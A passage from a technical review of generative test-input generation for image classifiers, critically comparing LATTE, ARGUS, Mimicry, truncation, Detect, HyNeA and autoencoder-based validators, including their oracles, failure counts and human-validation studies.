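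LATTE encodes the seed and the anchor and divides the line between their codes into ten segments. A setting called the exploration degree, $E$, says how many segments to move. The description of the method never writes this step out as a formula, but with equal segments it is

$$z_{\text{mut}} = z_{\text{seed}} + \frac{E}{10}\,(z_{\text{anchor}} - z_{\text{seed}}).$$

This is the ARGUS mixture with $\lambda = E/10$, so the default of $E = 3$ corresponds to $\lambda = 0.3$. LATTE then snaps the result to the nearest codebook entries and decodes it. Each pair of seed and anchor gives one test image, and the model under test is not used until the images are finished.

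Duan and colleagues distinguish this from the crossover used in genetic algorithms because they say the anchor only supplies a direction. The formula gives little support for this distinction, since at $E = 3$ the anchor's code makes up 30% of the mixture before snapping. The anchor also affects how far the seed moves. The seed moves three tenths of the way to whichever anchor is used, so a 4 moves further towards a 0 whose code is far away than towards a 9 whose code is close.

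ARGUS needs a new generator for each $\lambda$, because its discriminators are trained on mixtures made at only one value. LATTE has no discriminators, and its autoencoder is trained without mixtures, so a tester can change $E$ without retraining. But nothing in this training encourages mixtures to decode well, and Berthelot and colleagues got poor results when they interpolated with a plain VQ-VAE.

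The reason for heading towards other classes is that models tend to be unsure between them. Duan and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional map of 8s and 9s, coloured by the entropy of LeNet-4's confidences,

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c.$$

The entropy is about 0.06 if the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to "8" and 0.01 to "9", and about 0.69 if it assigns 0.5 to each. On the map, entropy is close to zero in the middle of each class and much higher between classes. LATTE's MNIST images tend to have higher entropy than those from the baselines. This fits the design, but a model's prediction should be uncertain for a shape halfway between an 8 and a 9, because a person would be unsure too.

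### A changed answer and a disagreement

LATTE has two oracles. With one model $f$, a generated input $x'$ counts as a failure if the model's output on it differs from its output on the seed $x$ ($f(x') \neq f(x)$). With two models, $x'$ counts as a failure if their outputs on it differ ($f_1(x') \neq f_2(x')$).

The one-model experiments use only correctly classified seeds, so $f(x)$ is the seed's true label. The rule therefore counts the same images as the seed-label oracle in the ARGUS experiments would, but Duan and colleagues make a different claim about them. They write that changed predictions are "not interpreted as definitive semantic errors" and call them violations of decision stability, meaning that the model is too sensitive to a small change.

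This is better than treating every changed answer as a mistake, but it still assumes that the image has kept its class. The paper's wording is also less cautious later, where it describes the default setting as "potent in revealing bugs".

The two-model rule works better for images that change class. Once a 4 has completely turned into a 9, two good models will both classify it as a 9, so the rule records no failure. But it doesn't exclude digits halfway between a 4 and a 9, on which good models are most likely to disagree.

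### Results on one model

The experiment uses 100 seeds, with 10,000 inputs generated per seed, and was repeated ten times. The ARGUS experiment used only ten seeds, so this design is much better in principle. The baselines are SINVAD, which searches a VAE's latent space with random noise, and Mimicry, which repeatedly adjusts StyleGAN codes in response to the model's outputs.

| Model | SINVAD | Mimicry | LATTE |
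|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-4 (MNIST) | 322 | 2,451 | 2,982 |
| LeNet-5 (MNIST) | 298 | 2,314 | 2,875 |
| VGG16 (CIFAR-10) | 684 | 4,287 | 5,513 |
| ResNet18 (CIFAR-10) | 612 | 4,062 | 4,802 |
| VGG19 (ImageNet) | 942 | 5,614 | 6,137 |
| ResNet50 (ImageNet) | 815 | 5,429 | 6,284 |

The paper doesn't make clear how many images these failure counts are out of. They are almost certainly averages per seed, because the run times beside them are for 10,000 images, the number of inputs for each seed. LATTE's 2,875 failures on LeNet-5 would then be a rate of 28.8%. If the counts were totals over all 100 seeds, or a million images, the rate would be 0.3%.

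On that reading, LATTE reports between 6.5 and 9.6 times as many failures as SINVAD, but only 9% to 29% more than Mimicry. Its speed advantage over Mimicry is larger. Generating and checking 10,000 images for LeNet-5 takes LATTE 8.4 seconds, SINVAD 11.4 and Mimicry 39.4. For ResNet50 the times are 51.3, 72.3 and 198.4 seconds. LATTE can decode its images in large batches because none of them depends on how the model answered an earlier one. (The times leave out training the generators.)

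LATTE produced at least one failure from each of the 100 seeds, Mimicry from 98% or 99% of them, and SINVAD from only 29% to 44%. Duan and colleagues attach little importance to the difference between LATTE and Mimicry, since almost any seed will fail at least once in 10,000 tries.

The comparison with SINVAD is harder to interpret. SINVAD searches step by step for an image that changes the model's answer while staying as close as possible to the seed. If the budget of 10,000 includes every image it tries along the way, most of the budget goes to images that were never likely to fail. The run times suggest that the budget does include them. In the LATTE paper's two-model experiment on MNIST, SINVAD takes only about a quarter longer than CIT4DNN, whereas Dola and colleagues reported that CIT4DNN ran 90 times faster. A failure count also favors a method that makes thousands of moderately altered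 images over one that looks for a single, minimally altered image.

### Four counts that match ARGUS

Four of the six LATTE counts are identical to the error rates that the ARGUS paper gives for $\lambda = 0.3$:

| Model | ARGUS error rate | LATTE failures per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 55.13% | 5,513 |
| ResNet18 | 48.02% | 4,802 |
| VGG19 | 61.37% | 6,137 |
| ResNet50 | 62.84% | 6,284 |
| LeNet4 | 45.56% | 2,982 |
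| LeNet5 | 43.75% | 2,875 |

The ARGUS and LATTE experiments should have differed in almost every respect. ARGUS used ten seeds, 30,000 anchors per seed, two discriminators and the first 50 classes of ImageNet, while LATTE used 100 seeds, 10,000 anchors per seed, no discriminators and all 1,000 classes. The classifiers also differ, since ResNet18 scores 85.24% on the ordinary test set in one paper and 88.31% in the other.

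This is very unlikely to be a coincidence. LATTE's count on ResNet50 has a standard deviation of about 218 between runs, so repeating the experiment would easily move the ten-run average by 70. Even if both methods had the same true rate on all four networks, the chance of four exact matches would be less than one in a hundred million.

Duan and colleagues don't explain the matches. Most likely, these four figures come from the ARGUS experiments, or both papers use the same runs. In either case, LATTE's results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet don't independently confirm ARGUS. They may not even come from a method without discriminators. If so, the comparison with Mimicry on those datasets uses figures from different experiments.

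The paper gives two different failure counts for LeNet-5 on MNIST. The section that varies $E$ reports "over 4,300" failures at $E = 3$, while the main table reports 2,875 for the same number of seeds and inputs. ARGUS's 43.75% would be 4,375 in 10,000, which fits the higher figure, so the text may have kept an older number after the table changed. The paper leaves it unclear whether LATTE makes LeNet-5 change its answer on 29% of images or about 44%.

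### Results on two models

For the two-model oracle, Duan and colleagues start from seeds that both models label the same way and generate 10,000 images per dataset. They leave out Mimicry because its search is defined for a single model. They add CIT4DNN, which uses no seeds and spreads its tests over combinations of latent values.

| Dataset | SINVAD | CIT4DNN | LATTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 264 | 718 | 2,756 |
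| FashionMNIST | 676 | 2,696 | 4,726 |
| SVHN | 738 | 2,463 | 4,991 |

LATTE reports nearly four times as many disagreements as CIT4DNN on MNIST and about twice as many on the other two datasets. All three methods take between 8 and 15 seconds, so speed matters little in the comparison.

CIT4DNN's rates for clothing and house numbers, 27.0% and 24.6%, match its published results for its rarest inputs. The LATTE paper doesn't say which part of the latent space it had CIT4DNN cover, but the match suggests it was the part where CIT4DNN finds the most failures, which would make the comparison fair. A cap of 10,000 images may still have put CIT4DNN at a disadvantage, because at its usual settings it needs 14,658 tests to cover every three-way combination for MNIST.

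The more serious doubt is whether LATTE's images are ambiguous. LeNet-4 gets 0.96% of the real test digits wrong and LeNet-5 gets 1.33% wrong, so they can disagree on at most 2.3% of them. They disagree on 27.6% of LATTE's digits, twelve times that limit. Some of CIT4DNN's digits may already have been ambiguous, and LATTE deliberately moves its images into the region between classes.

Duan and colleagues also count how many different pairs of answers the disagreements produce. If one model labels an image "4" and the other labels it "9", that counts as one pair, and ten classes allow 45 pairs. LATTE covers the most pairs on all three datasets, even after the researchers randomly reduce every method's failures to the same number, so reporting more failures doesn't fully explain its lead. But wide coverage is to be expected from LATTE's ambiguous images, because it draws its anchors evenly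 from all the other classes.

### How much is due to the autoencoder

Each method in these comparisons uses its own generative model, and Duan and colleagues acknowledge that they are comparing "complete testing pipelines" rather than search strategies alone. LATTE's lead over SINVAD could therefore come from moving towards anchors, from the VQ-VAE or from both. Running SINVAD's search in LATTE's latent space, or taking LATTE's step in SINVAD's latent space, would have separated the effect of the search from that of the generative model.

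They did compare autoencoders within LATTE. At $E = 3$, they replaced the VQ-VAE with an ordinary VAE of matching capacity, and also tried codebooks of 128, 256 and 512 entries. For each version they measured the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the averages $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of a pretrained network's features for real and generated images:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

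The subscripts stand for real and generated, and lower is better. A second measure, density, uses the five nearest neighbours to judge whether generated images lie where real ones are common. All three VQ-VAEs beat the VAE on both measures, and Duan and colleagues chose 512 entries as the best compromise. (They say that larger codebooks gave less stable results, but 512 is the largest size in the comparison.)

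This is the only part of the paper that compares generated images with real data in general rather than with their own seeds. It's reasonable evidence that a codebook helps keep images in-distribution. It doesn't show that LATTE's images are more realistic than SINVAD's or Mimicry's, because it includes neither method. It also omits failure counts, so it can't show how much of LATTE's lead comes from the codebook.

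### Semantic drift

To check how far images stray from their seeds, Duan and colleagues use DINOv2, a vision network that learned from images without labels. It turns an image $x$ into a list of features $\phi(x)$. Semantic drift is the cosine distance between the features of the seed and those of the generated image,

$$d(x, x') = 1 - \frac{\phi(x) \cdot \phi(x')}{\lVert \phi(x) \rVert\, \lVert \phi(x') \rVert}.$$

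It is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. Unlike a pixel comparison, it shouldn't change much when a digit moves slightly to one side.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LATTE | 0.112 ± 0.052 | 0.103 ± 0.053 | 0.066 ± 0.046 |
| SINVAD | 0.135 ± 0.056 | 0.124 ± 0.055 | 0.093 ± 0.048 |
| Mimicry | 0.159 ± 0.067 | 0.142 ± 0.060 | 0.114 ± 0.051 |

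LATTE has the lowest average on every dataset, but the ranges overlap heavily. If the spread is across images and roughly bell-shaped, a random LATTE digit would be closer to its seed than a random SINVAD digit about 62% of the time. The paper describes the averaged images inconsistently, as "failure-inducing" in one place and "generated" in another. An average over all generated images would include the many that the model still classified as before, and these have probably moved less than the failures.

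The table doesn't include the typical drift between two real 4s, or between a 4 and a 9, which would help in interpreting its values. If two different 4s are usually 0.2 apart, then 0.112 is a small change. But if an open-topped 4 and a 9 in the same handwriting are only 0.1 apart, an image with a drift of 0.112 could easily have changed class.

The objection to ARGUS's similarity scores also applies here. DINOv2 measures likeness better than squared pixel differences do, but closeness to the seed is still a proxy for a preserved label. Duan and colleagues did not ask people to classify a sample of the images. They print some examples, which they describe as visually plausible, and in discussing threats to validity they rely on semantic drift and on the images coming from a latent space.

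### How far to move

The drift ranking also depends on $E$. Duan and colleagues tried every value from 1 to 5. Failures on one model rise quickly at first and level off around $E = 3$ or 4, while drift keeps rising. On MNIST, drift rises from 0.112 at $E = 3$ to about 0.29 at $E = 5$, well above Mimicry's 0.159. On ImageNet, it stays below 0.18. They chose $E = 3$ because higher values add more drift but few extra failures, and they ruled out values above 5 because the images start to look more like the anchor than the seed.

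That is a sensible way to choose a setting, but the failure count can't stay level. At $E = 10$ every image is a rebuilt anchor, and the one-model oracle would count nearly all of them as failures. The count therefore has to climb from less than half of the images to almost all of them between $E = 4$ and $E = 10$, and most of the added failures would be correct answers. Some images presumably change class much earlier.

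With two models the curve should look different, because near the anchor both should recognise the same real digit and agree again. Disagreements rise substantially from $E = 1$ to $E = 5$ on all three datasets. If the count peaks around the middle of the path and then falls, many of the disagreements are probably about images that are halfway between two classes. The experiments stop at $E = 5$, which leaves out the half of the path where this fall would appear.

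## Mimicry and truncation: interpolating in a StyleGAN

ARGUS and LATTE fix how far to move a seed and generate all their images before running the model under test. Mimicry instead uses the model's outputs to decide how much of the anchor to mix in. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weissl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) presents Mimicry as a way to find images on a model's decision boundary, where the model is equally confident in two classes. The method is black-box and needs only the model's confidences. It interpolates in a StyleGAN, a GAN that gives the tester control over separate layers of the image.

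### A code for every layer

A plain GAN feeds a random code $z$ directly into its generator. StyleGAN, which Karras, Laine and Aila introduced in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), first uses a mapping network to turn $z$ into an intermediate code $w$. The $z$ codes must follow a Gaussian distribution whatever the images look like, but training can arrange the $w$ codes to suit the data.

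The generator then builds the image in layers, from coarse to fine. Normally every layer receives the same code $w$, but a tester can give each layer its own. *StyleGAN2 Distillation for Feed-forward Image Manipulation* (2020) calls the larger space of per-layer codes W+ and notes that varying the code at different layers changes details at different scales. According to Weissl and colleagues, the first three layers of StyleGAN2 tend to control overall shape and perspective, the next four control textures and finer structure, and the last layers mostly affect colour. Mixing a blue car with a white truck therefore gives different hybrids depending on which layers receive the truck's code.

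### Searching for the mixture

Mimicry asks a conditional StyleGAN for an image of a chosen class, and draws again if the model under test gives it a different label. The accepted image is the seed, with code $w_0$. Mimicry then looks at the model's second most likely class for the seed. If the seed is a 5 and the runner-up is "6", StyleGAN draws a 6, whose code $w_g$ is the anchor. The mixed code is

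$$w' = \kappa\, w_0 + (1-\kappa)\, w_g.$$

Here $\kappa$ is the seed's share of the mixture, so 1 gives the seed and 0 gives the anchor, the opposite of $\lambda$. It has a separate weight for each layer, so a mixture can keep the seed's shape and take most of its texture from the anchor.

An evolutionary algorithm called AGE-MOEA-2, which can handle several objectives at once, starts from random weights and improves them. With $y_s$ for the model's confidence in the seed's class and $y_t$ for its confidence in the rival class, the main objective is to minimise

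$$\frac{\lvert y_s - y_t \rvert}{y_s + y_t}.$$

Confidences of 0.60 and 0.30 score 0.33, and 0.45 and 0.45 score 0, the best possible score. Two confidences of 0.05 also score 0, even though a third class might have the remaining 0.90. The rival can change during the search. If the model's confidence in "8" rises above its confidence in "6" for an image of a 5, Mimicry can search for the boundary with "8" instead.

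The other objective rewards weights that differ from those of the previous round, so that the search doesn't settle too early. It compares only the weights, not the images. On CIFAR-10 it pushed many of the weights towards 0 or 1, so Mimicry was often close to swapping whole layers between the two images. Without this objective, the weights were more evenly spread.

Neither objective penalises distance from the seed, whereas SINVAD's fitness function does. Mimicry can therefore change a digit by any amount on the way to the boundary. An image near the boundary may fall on either side of it, so a successful search doesn't always produce a reported failure.

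### How close it gets

Weissl and colleagues tested the same type of network, a WideResNet-50-2, on MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ten animal classes from ImageNet. Its accuracy was about 81% on CIFAR-10, 82% on the ImageNet classes and above 90% on the other three datasets. They compared Mimicry with SINVAD on all five datasets. They also compared it with DeepJanus, which moves the control points of a vector drawing, on the three datasets where such drawings were available. Each tool generated ten images per class and could query the model up to 15,000 times per image.

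They measured closeness to the boundary as the distance between the model's confidences and an even split between two classes. Mimicry got closest on every dataset, though its lead over SINVAD on MNIST was not statistically significant ($p = 0.28$). They also measured the escape ratio, the share of images for which the seed's class is no longer among the model's top two. A low escape ratio means that most of the images are still at a boundary of the class being tested. (SINVAD's "class escape rate" is a different measure, the share of successful searches.)

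| Dataset | Mimicry | SINVAD | DeepJanus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| FashionMNIST | 0 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 0.30 | – |
| ImageNet | 0.07 | 0.59 | – |

SINVAD did poorly on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet partly for a technical reason. Its program makes smaller changes when the search stalls and eventually stops, and on these two datasets it stopped at the earliest possible point. SINVAD clearly didn't work there as published, but the comparison can't show whether random noise is a worse way to search than interpolation, because SINVAD hardly searched and used a different generative model.

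Weissl and colleagues also claim a significant lead in label coverage, which measures how evenly the images are spread over the possible rival classes. Their statistical tests support this in only three of eight comparisons, those against DeepJanus on SVHN and against SINVAD on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. An even spread isn't obviously desirable either, because, as they point out, a 7 has sensible boundaries with 1 and 5 but probably not with 8.

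The larger generator makes Mimicry slow. For 15,000 iterations, it needs about 79 seconds on MNIST and 413 on ImageNet, compared with about 3 and 8 for SINVAD. LATTE, which skips the search, reported somewhat more failures than Mimicry in much less time.

### Digits that divide people too

Weissl and colleagues also asked people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, what they saw in ten images from each tool. About 20 people per dataset gave usable answers. They selected every class they recognised in an image, or "Not applicable" if they recognised none. Each cell gives the percentages of answers that named the seed's class, the rival class, and any class at all.

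| Dataset | Mimicry | SINVAD | DeepJanus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46 / 42 / 97 | 36 / 27 / 79 | 69 / 9 / 83 |
| FashionMNIST | 42 / 28 / 94 | 27 / 21 / 76 | 27 / 21 / 82 |
| SVHN | 24 / 33 / 87 | 13 / 23 / 67 | 33 / 8 / 79 |
| CIFAR-10 | 47 / 9 / 80 | 26 / 12 / 59 | – |
| ImageNet | 19 / 6 / 71 | 24 / 6 / 71 | – |

Mimicry's images are the most valid on every dataset, although its lead on ImageNet is negligible. On MNIST, people were almost as divided between the two digits as the model was. Like SINVAD's ambiguous digits, these images succeed as boundary tests but are much less useful for finding mistakes. On house numbers, people named the rival digit more often than the seed's digit, so counting every changed answer as a failure would often penalise a model for agreeing with people.

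DeepJanus's digits lie further from the boundary, but they may be better evidence of faults. DeepJanus searches for pairs of similar images that the model treats differently, and 69% of the answers on MNIST still matched the seed's digit. The model is much more likely to be wrong when it changes its answer on such an image.

The ImageNet results are hard to interpret. Most answers named a class, but only a quarter named the seed's class or the rival. Weissl and colleagues suggest that mixing two classes can produce unfamiliar objects, while SINVAD mainly blurs the picture and leaves the original animal recognisable. The ten classes also include three sharks and two rays, which many people can't tell apart. The study doesn't include results for unaltered seeds, which would have shown how much of the confusion was due to the animals being hard to identify in the first place.

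### Pulling codes towards the average

StyleGAN has a simple control that should make such images easier to recognise. A generator learns rare kinds of image badly because it sees few of them in training, so codes close to the average tend to give better pictures. Truncation moves a code towards the average code $\bar{w}$:

$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi\,(w - \bar{w}).$$

At $\psi = 1$ the code is unchanged, and at $\psi = 0$ every code becomes the average. If one number in the code is 2.0 and its average is 0.5, setting $\psi$ to 0.6 gives $0.5 + 0.6 \times 1.5 = 1.4$. In *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, the average code of a generator trained on faces produces a sort of average face. Truncation makes the images better but less varied. *Multi-level Latent Space Structuring for Generative Control* (2022) reports that truncation reduces variety much less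 if it accounts for clusters in the latent space.

Interpolation already has some of the effect of truncation, because a straight-line mixture of two codes usually lies closer to the average than either code does. This was a drawback in a Gaussian latent space, but in StyleGAN's intermediate space, moving towards the average tends to improve the image. That may be part of the reason Mimicry's mixtures are so often recognisable.

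Truncation is roughly the opposite of CIT4DNN's search for rare inputs. It excludes some unusual inputs so that people can recognize the images.

### The smallest change that flips the answer

Merabishvili, Weissl and Stocco measured this trade-off in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*. They replaced Mimicry's evolutionary search with a simpler one with a single interpolation factor. StyleGAN generates a seed image, and the program keeps it only if the model under test gives it the right label with enough confidence. The program then truncates both the seed's code and a code from one of the model's most likely rival classes, and mixes the two in a chosen set of layers. As before, $\lambda$ is the rival code's share of the mix.

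A binary search looks for the smallest $\lambda$ that changes the model's answer. It might start at 0.5. If the answer has changed there, the smallest value must be 0.5 or less, so the search tries 0.25 next. Otherwise it tries 0.75. Each step halves the remaining range, so ten steps narrow it to about a thousandth. The search assumes that the answer changes only once along the path. If the answer changed at 0.2, changed back at 0.3 and changed again at 0.6, the search would find the change at 0.6 and miss the one at 0.2.

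Stopping at the smallest $\lambda$ helps keep the seed's class, and so do two filters. The mixed image must have a structural similarity (SSIM) of at least 0.95 with the truncated seed and stay within a fixed pixel distance of it. For comparison, ARGUS's MNIST images have an average SSIM of 0.91 at $\lambda = 0.2$. Neither filter compares the mixed image with the original seed, so neither limits how much truncation changes the picture.

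For each setting, the search ran until it had 25 images that passed the filters and changed the model's answer. Two annotators saw each image with its source class and answered yes or no to "Is this image a valid example of this class?", settling disagreements by discussion. The question checks whether the image kept its label, and the annotators' answers are a far better oracle than the seed's label alone. Since every image had changed the model's answer, a "yes" means the annotators think the model is wrong.

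The question is a little leading, though. An annotator who sees a digit halfway between a 4 and a 9, labelled "4", may well accept it as a 4, and might have accepted it as a 9 if it had been labelled "9". Disagreements were settled by discussion and the paper gives no rate of agreement, so readers can't tell how many images were ambiguous.

### What truncation gains and loses

The table gives the number of validated images out of 25. Diversity is the average LPIPS distance between pairs of validated images, so higher values mean more variety. LPIPS compares images by the features a neural network extracts from them.

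| Setting | MNIST: validated | Diversity | FashionMNIST: validated | Diversity | CIFAR-10: validated | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 11 | 0.194 | 23 | 0.240 | 13 | 0.424 |
| ψ = 0.9 | 12 | 0.224 | 24 | 0.236 | 13 | 0.404 |
| ψ = 0.8 | 16 | 0.215 | 25 | 0.173 | 16 | 0.400 |
| ψ = 0.7 | 14 | 0.190 | 25 | 0.203 | 15 | 0.406 |
| ψ = 0.6 | 20 | 0.152 | 24 | 0.166 | 17 | 0.383 |
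| ψ = 0.5 | 17 | 0.143 | 25 | 0.170 | 16 | 0.338 |
| Adaptive | 15 | 0.252 | 22 | 0.214 | 13 | 0.421 |

Without truncation, the annotators rejected 14 of the 25 reported failures on MNIST, even though every image had passed a strict similarity filter. At $\psi = 0.6$ they rejected only five, but diversity fell by about a fifth. On CIFAR-10 the number of validated images rose from 13 to 17. On the clothing images there was almost no room for improvement.

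These samples are very small. If truncation made no difference on MNIST, a gap as wide as 11 against 20 would occur about one time in fifty, treating the images as independent. That is fairly good evidence, but 0.6 is the best of five settings, and the counts go up and down between neighbouring settings. On CIFAR-10, a gap of 13 against 17 would occur by chance about two times in five. It's reasonable to believe that moderate truncation helps on MNIST, but there is little evidence that 0.6 is better than 0.5.

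### Seeds tried and pictures checked

The adaptive setting chooses $\psi$ separately for each seed. If the model doesn't recognise a seed confidently enough at $\psi = 1$, the program lowers $\psi$ in steps until the model does, instead of discarding the seed. Merabishvili and colleagues call such seeds "salvaged" and expect them to lie close to the decision boundary. On MNIST, 12 of the 15 validated images came from salvaged seeds.

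This made the search much more efficient on MNIST, where it produced 15 validated failures from 161 seeds, compared with 11 from 504 without truncation. On FashionMNIST, the number of seeds fell similarly, from 431 to 169. On CIFAR-10, the adaptive schedule barely helped, producing 13 validated images from 255 seeds instead of 275, whereas a fixed $\psi$ of 0.5 produced 16 from 118.

The paper misleadingly describes the saving as a reduction in human effort. A program tries the seeds, and people check only the 25 resulting images in each case. Annotators confirmed 15 failures with the adaptive schedule and 20 with $\psi$ fixed at 0.6. A team with plenty of computing time and few annotators should therefore prefer the fixed setting on MNIST.

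The paper defines "fault rate" as the share of validated images that the model gets wrong, but this would always be 100%, because every image the annotators saw had changed the model's answer. The reported rates are actually validated failures divided by seeds tried: 11/504, or 2.2%, without truncation on MNIST, 4.4% at $\psi = 0.6$ and 9.3% with the adaptive schedule. These rates are not comparable with ARGUS's error rates, which involve no human check.

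Merabishvili and colleagues also tried truncation without an anchor. This method, called first-flip, lowers $\psi$ in steps and stops as soon as the model's prediction changes. In one MNIST example, the untruncated image was unreadable, but the model classified it as the requested digit. At $\psi = 0.55$ the image clearly showed that digit, but the model misclassified it. First-flip produced 19 validated images out of 25 on MNIST, 16 on CIFAR-10 and all 25 on FashionMNIST, where it needed only 93 seeds.

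It's surprising that moving a code towards the average changes the model's prediction, since images near the average should be the most typical. This may be because the average covers all ten classes, in which case truncation also removes some of the features that distinguish a 4 from other digits. The paper doesn't say whether each class has its own average.

According to the paper's abstract, mixing finds faults at a higher rate than truncation alone, but in the conclusions of its comparison, first-flip is described as the most efficient method. First-flip finds about twice as many validated failures per seed as the best mixing setting on FashionMNIST, but less than half as many on the other two datasets.

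### Detect: one feature at a time

Mimicry and truncation both change many properties of an image at once, so you can't tell which property caused a failure. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) presents Detect, a tool that changes one StyleGAN channel at a time. Channels are the style values that each layer computes from its $w$, and a single channel often controls one visible feature, such as glasses or eyebrows. The paper's generator has 9,088 channels.

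Detect generates an image and uses gradients to estimate which channels most affect the model's score for the target class. It shifts each of these channels in the direction that should lower the score, and keeps the shifts that reduce it by at least 40%. Detect then gives the original image, the changed image and a map of their differences to a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures. For a classifier that detects glasses, the vision-language model's task is to determine whether glasses have appeared or disappeared.

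If the glasses haven't changed, the correct label stays the same, and Detect records the feature as spurious, meaning that it affects the model but is irrelevant to the task. If the glasses did change, Detect adjusts the channel further to find where the model's prediction changes, and uses the vision-language model to label the new image. This handles the oracle problem more sensibly than always keeping the seed's label, but the new label depends on another neural network, which may also make mistakes.

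The most interesting result compares two classifiers that detect glasses on faces with over 99% accuracy. One is a fully trained convolutional network. The other is SWAG, a vision transformer whose pre-trained part is kept fixed. Chen and colleagues chose it for its reported robustness to spurious features. Yet 65% of the influential channels were relevant to glasses for the convolutional network, compared with 41% for SWAG. SWAG's spurious features included lighting and face width, while the convolutional network's included eyebrow height and clothing. A test set would hardly have distinguished the two models. However, a feature can count as spurious here by lowering the model's score without causing a wrong answer.

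On all four tasks, Detect was faster than Mimicry and changed the images less. Detect got closer to the boundary for glasses, Mimicry got closer for cars, and there was no clear difference for dog breeds. For gender, only a simplified version of Detect that skips the relevance check got closer than Mimicry. Detect normally needs access to the model's weights. Its black-box version tries changing each channel in turn, which takes about 140 seconds instead of 6 and finds much weaker effects.

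### Adapting a diffusion model to each image

The other method from January 2026 gives up StyleGAN for a diffusion model. In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, Weissl and colleagues leave the diffusion model's own weights fixed and attach a trainable copy of some of its parts, the HyperNet. The connecting layers start with all their weights at zero, so at first the HyperNet has no effect and the system draws an ordinary image. The method, HyNeA, then trains the HyperNet to minimise

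$$\lVert x' - x \rVert + \text{CE}\big(f(x'),\, t\big),$$

where $x$ is the first image, $x'$ the current one, $f$ the model under test and $t$ the wrong answer that the tester wants. The second part (the cross-entropy) is small when the model is confident in $t$. Training sends gradients back through the model under test and the whole denoising process, redraws the image and repeats until the model gives a wrong answer. The next test image needs a new round of training. HyNeA has no anchor and doesn't interpolate, but it needs the model's gradients, so it is white-box.

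On ten ImageNet classes and three classifiers, every image HyNeA produced changed the classifier's prediction to the intended class. Mimicry changed the prediction for 82% to 95% of its images. HyNeA needed about 17 to 25 queries per image, and Mimicry about 2,500. The running times were closer, at 94 and 109 seconds on one of the classifiers, because each HyNeA step takes much longer.

The difference was larger in human ratings of label preservation. Twenty raters said whether an object of the original class was present, and the average score was 79% for HyNeA and 29% for Mimicry. Together with the earlier Mechanical Turk study, in which 19% of answers named the seed's class, these scores suggest that most of Mimicry's ImageNet images lose their class. However, Weissl and colleagues replaced Mimicry's original objectives with HyNeA's and allowed it at most 2,700 queries per image, compared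 with 15,000 in the original experiments.

HyNeA also resembles an adversarial attack in that it looks for a small pixel change that produces a chosen wrong answer. Some of the failures it finds may therefore come from the classifier's sensitivity to finely tuned patterns, even if the diffusion model makes those patterns look natural. The changes are at least large enough to see. On a version of SSIM that compares images at several scales, HyNeA's ImageNet images scored between 0.74 and 0.78 against their originals, whereas a typical attack produces images nearly identical to the originals. If the raters' judgement is representative, roughly four in five of HyNeA's failures are real mistakes by the classifier, but this estimate is based on only 20 images.

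## What people say the generated images show

HyNeA's raters looked at 20 images, but ARGUS produced 300,000 for each dataset and setting. No team will look at that many, so some researchers use automatic validators, which typically reject any image that an autoencoder reconstructs poorly.

### Telling digits from clothes

In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) built such a validator to check the tools DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic. Their VAE's decoder gives each pixel a mean and a spread instead of a single value. The validator scores an image by how probable its pixels are under those distributions, and rejects it if the score falls below a threshold.

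To set the threshold for MNIST, they scored the test digits together with the test images from FashionMNIST, which have the same size but show clothes. They tried a range of thresholds and kept the one with the highest F-measure,

$$F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

If the task is to pick out digits, the precision $P$ is the share of accepted images that are digits, and the recall $R$ is the share of digits that the validator accepts. A threshold that accepted 95 of 100 digits and 5 of 100 shirts would score 0.95 on all three measures. The best threshold for MNIST reached 0.99. For house numbers, with CIFAR-10 photographs in place of the clothes, the best threshold reached 0.94.

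The calibration is a good way to keep pictures of shirts out of a digit classifier, but it includes none of the kinds of image that test generators produce, which are digits with noise, digits with missing pieces and digits halfway between two classes.

By this standard, 42% of the generated images were invalid on average. "Invalid" here means out-of-distribution, since no one checked whether the images were readable. The validator rejected every DeepConcolic image. On MNIST, it rejected over 90% of the DeepXplore images with a pasted patch of random pixels, but under 1% of those with blacked-out squares. It rejected 36% to 46% of the DLFuzz digits made against three of the classifiers, and under 1% of those made against a fourth.

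Dola and colleagues then replaced the VAE with PixelCNN++, a generative model that computes an image's probability directly. Its F-measure on digits and clothes was also 0.99, but it rejected every DLFuzz digit, including those made against the fourth classifier. So even when two validators separate digits from clothes equally well, one can accept a slightly noisy digit that the other rejects.

### A threshold from false alarms

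*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2019) sets a threshold without using a second dataset. Its tool, SelfOracle, monitors the camera images of a simulated self-driving car. It warns when an autoencoder starts to reconstruct them poorly, which suggests conditions missing from the training data, such as heavy rain at night. SelfOracle predicted 77% of the crashes and departures from the road, up to six seconds ahead.

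SelfOracle starts from the reconstruction errors on normal images. If the error at each pixel roughly follows a bell curve, the sum of the squared errors roughly follows a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve that starts at zero and has a long tail on the right. SelfOracle fits this curve to the errors and chooses the threshold $\theta$ so that only a small share $\epsilon$ of the area lies beyond it:

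$$\int_{\theta}^{\infty} \mathrm{Gamma}(e;\, \alpha, \beta)\, de = \epsilon.$$

Here $e$ is the reconstruction error, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the fitted parameters. The tester chooses $\epsilon$, the share of normal images that the validator may wrongly reject. At 0.01%, the validator would reject about six of MNIST's 60,000 training digits.

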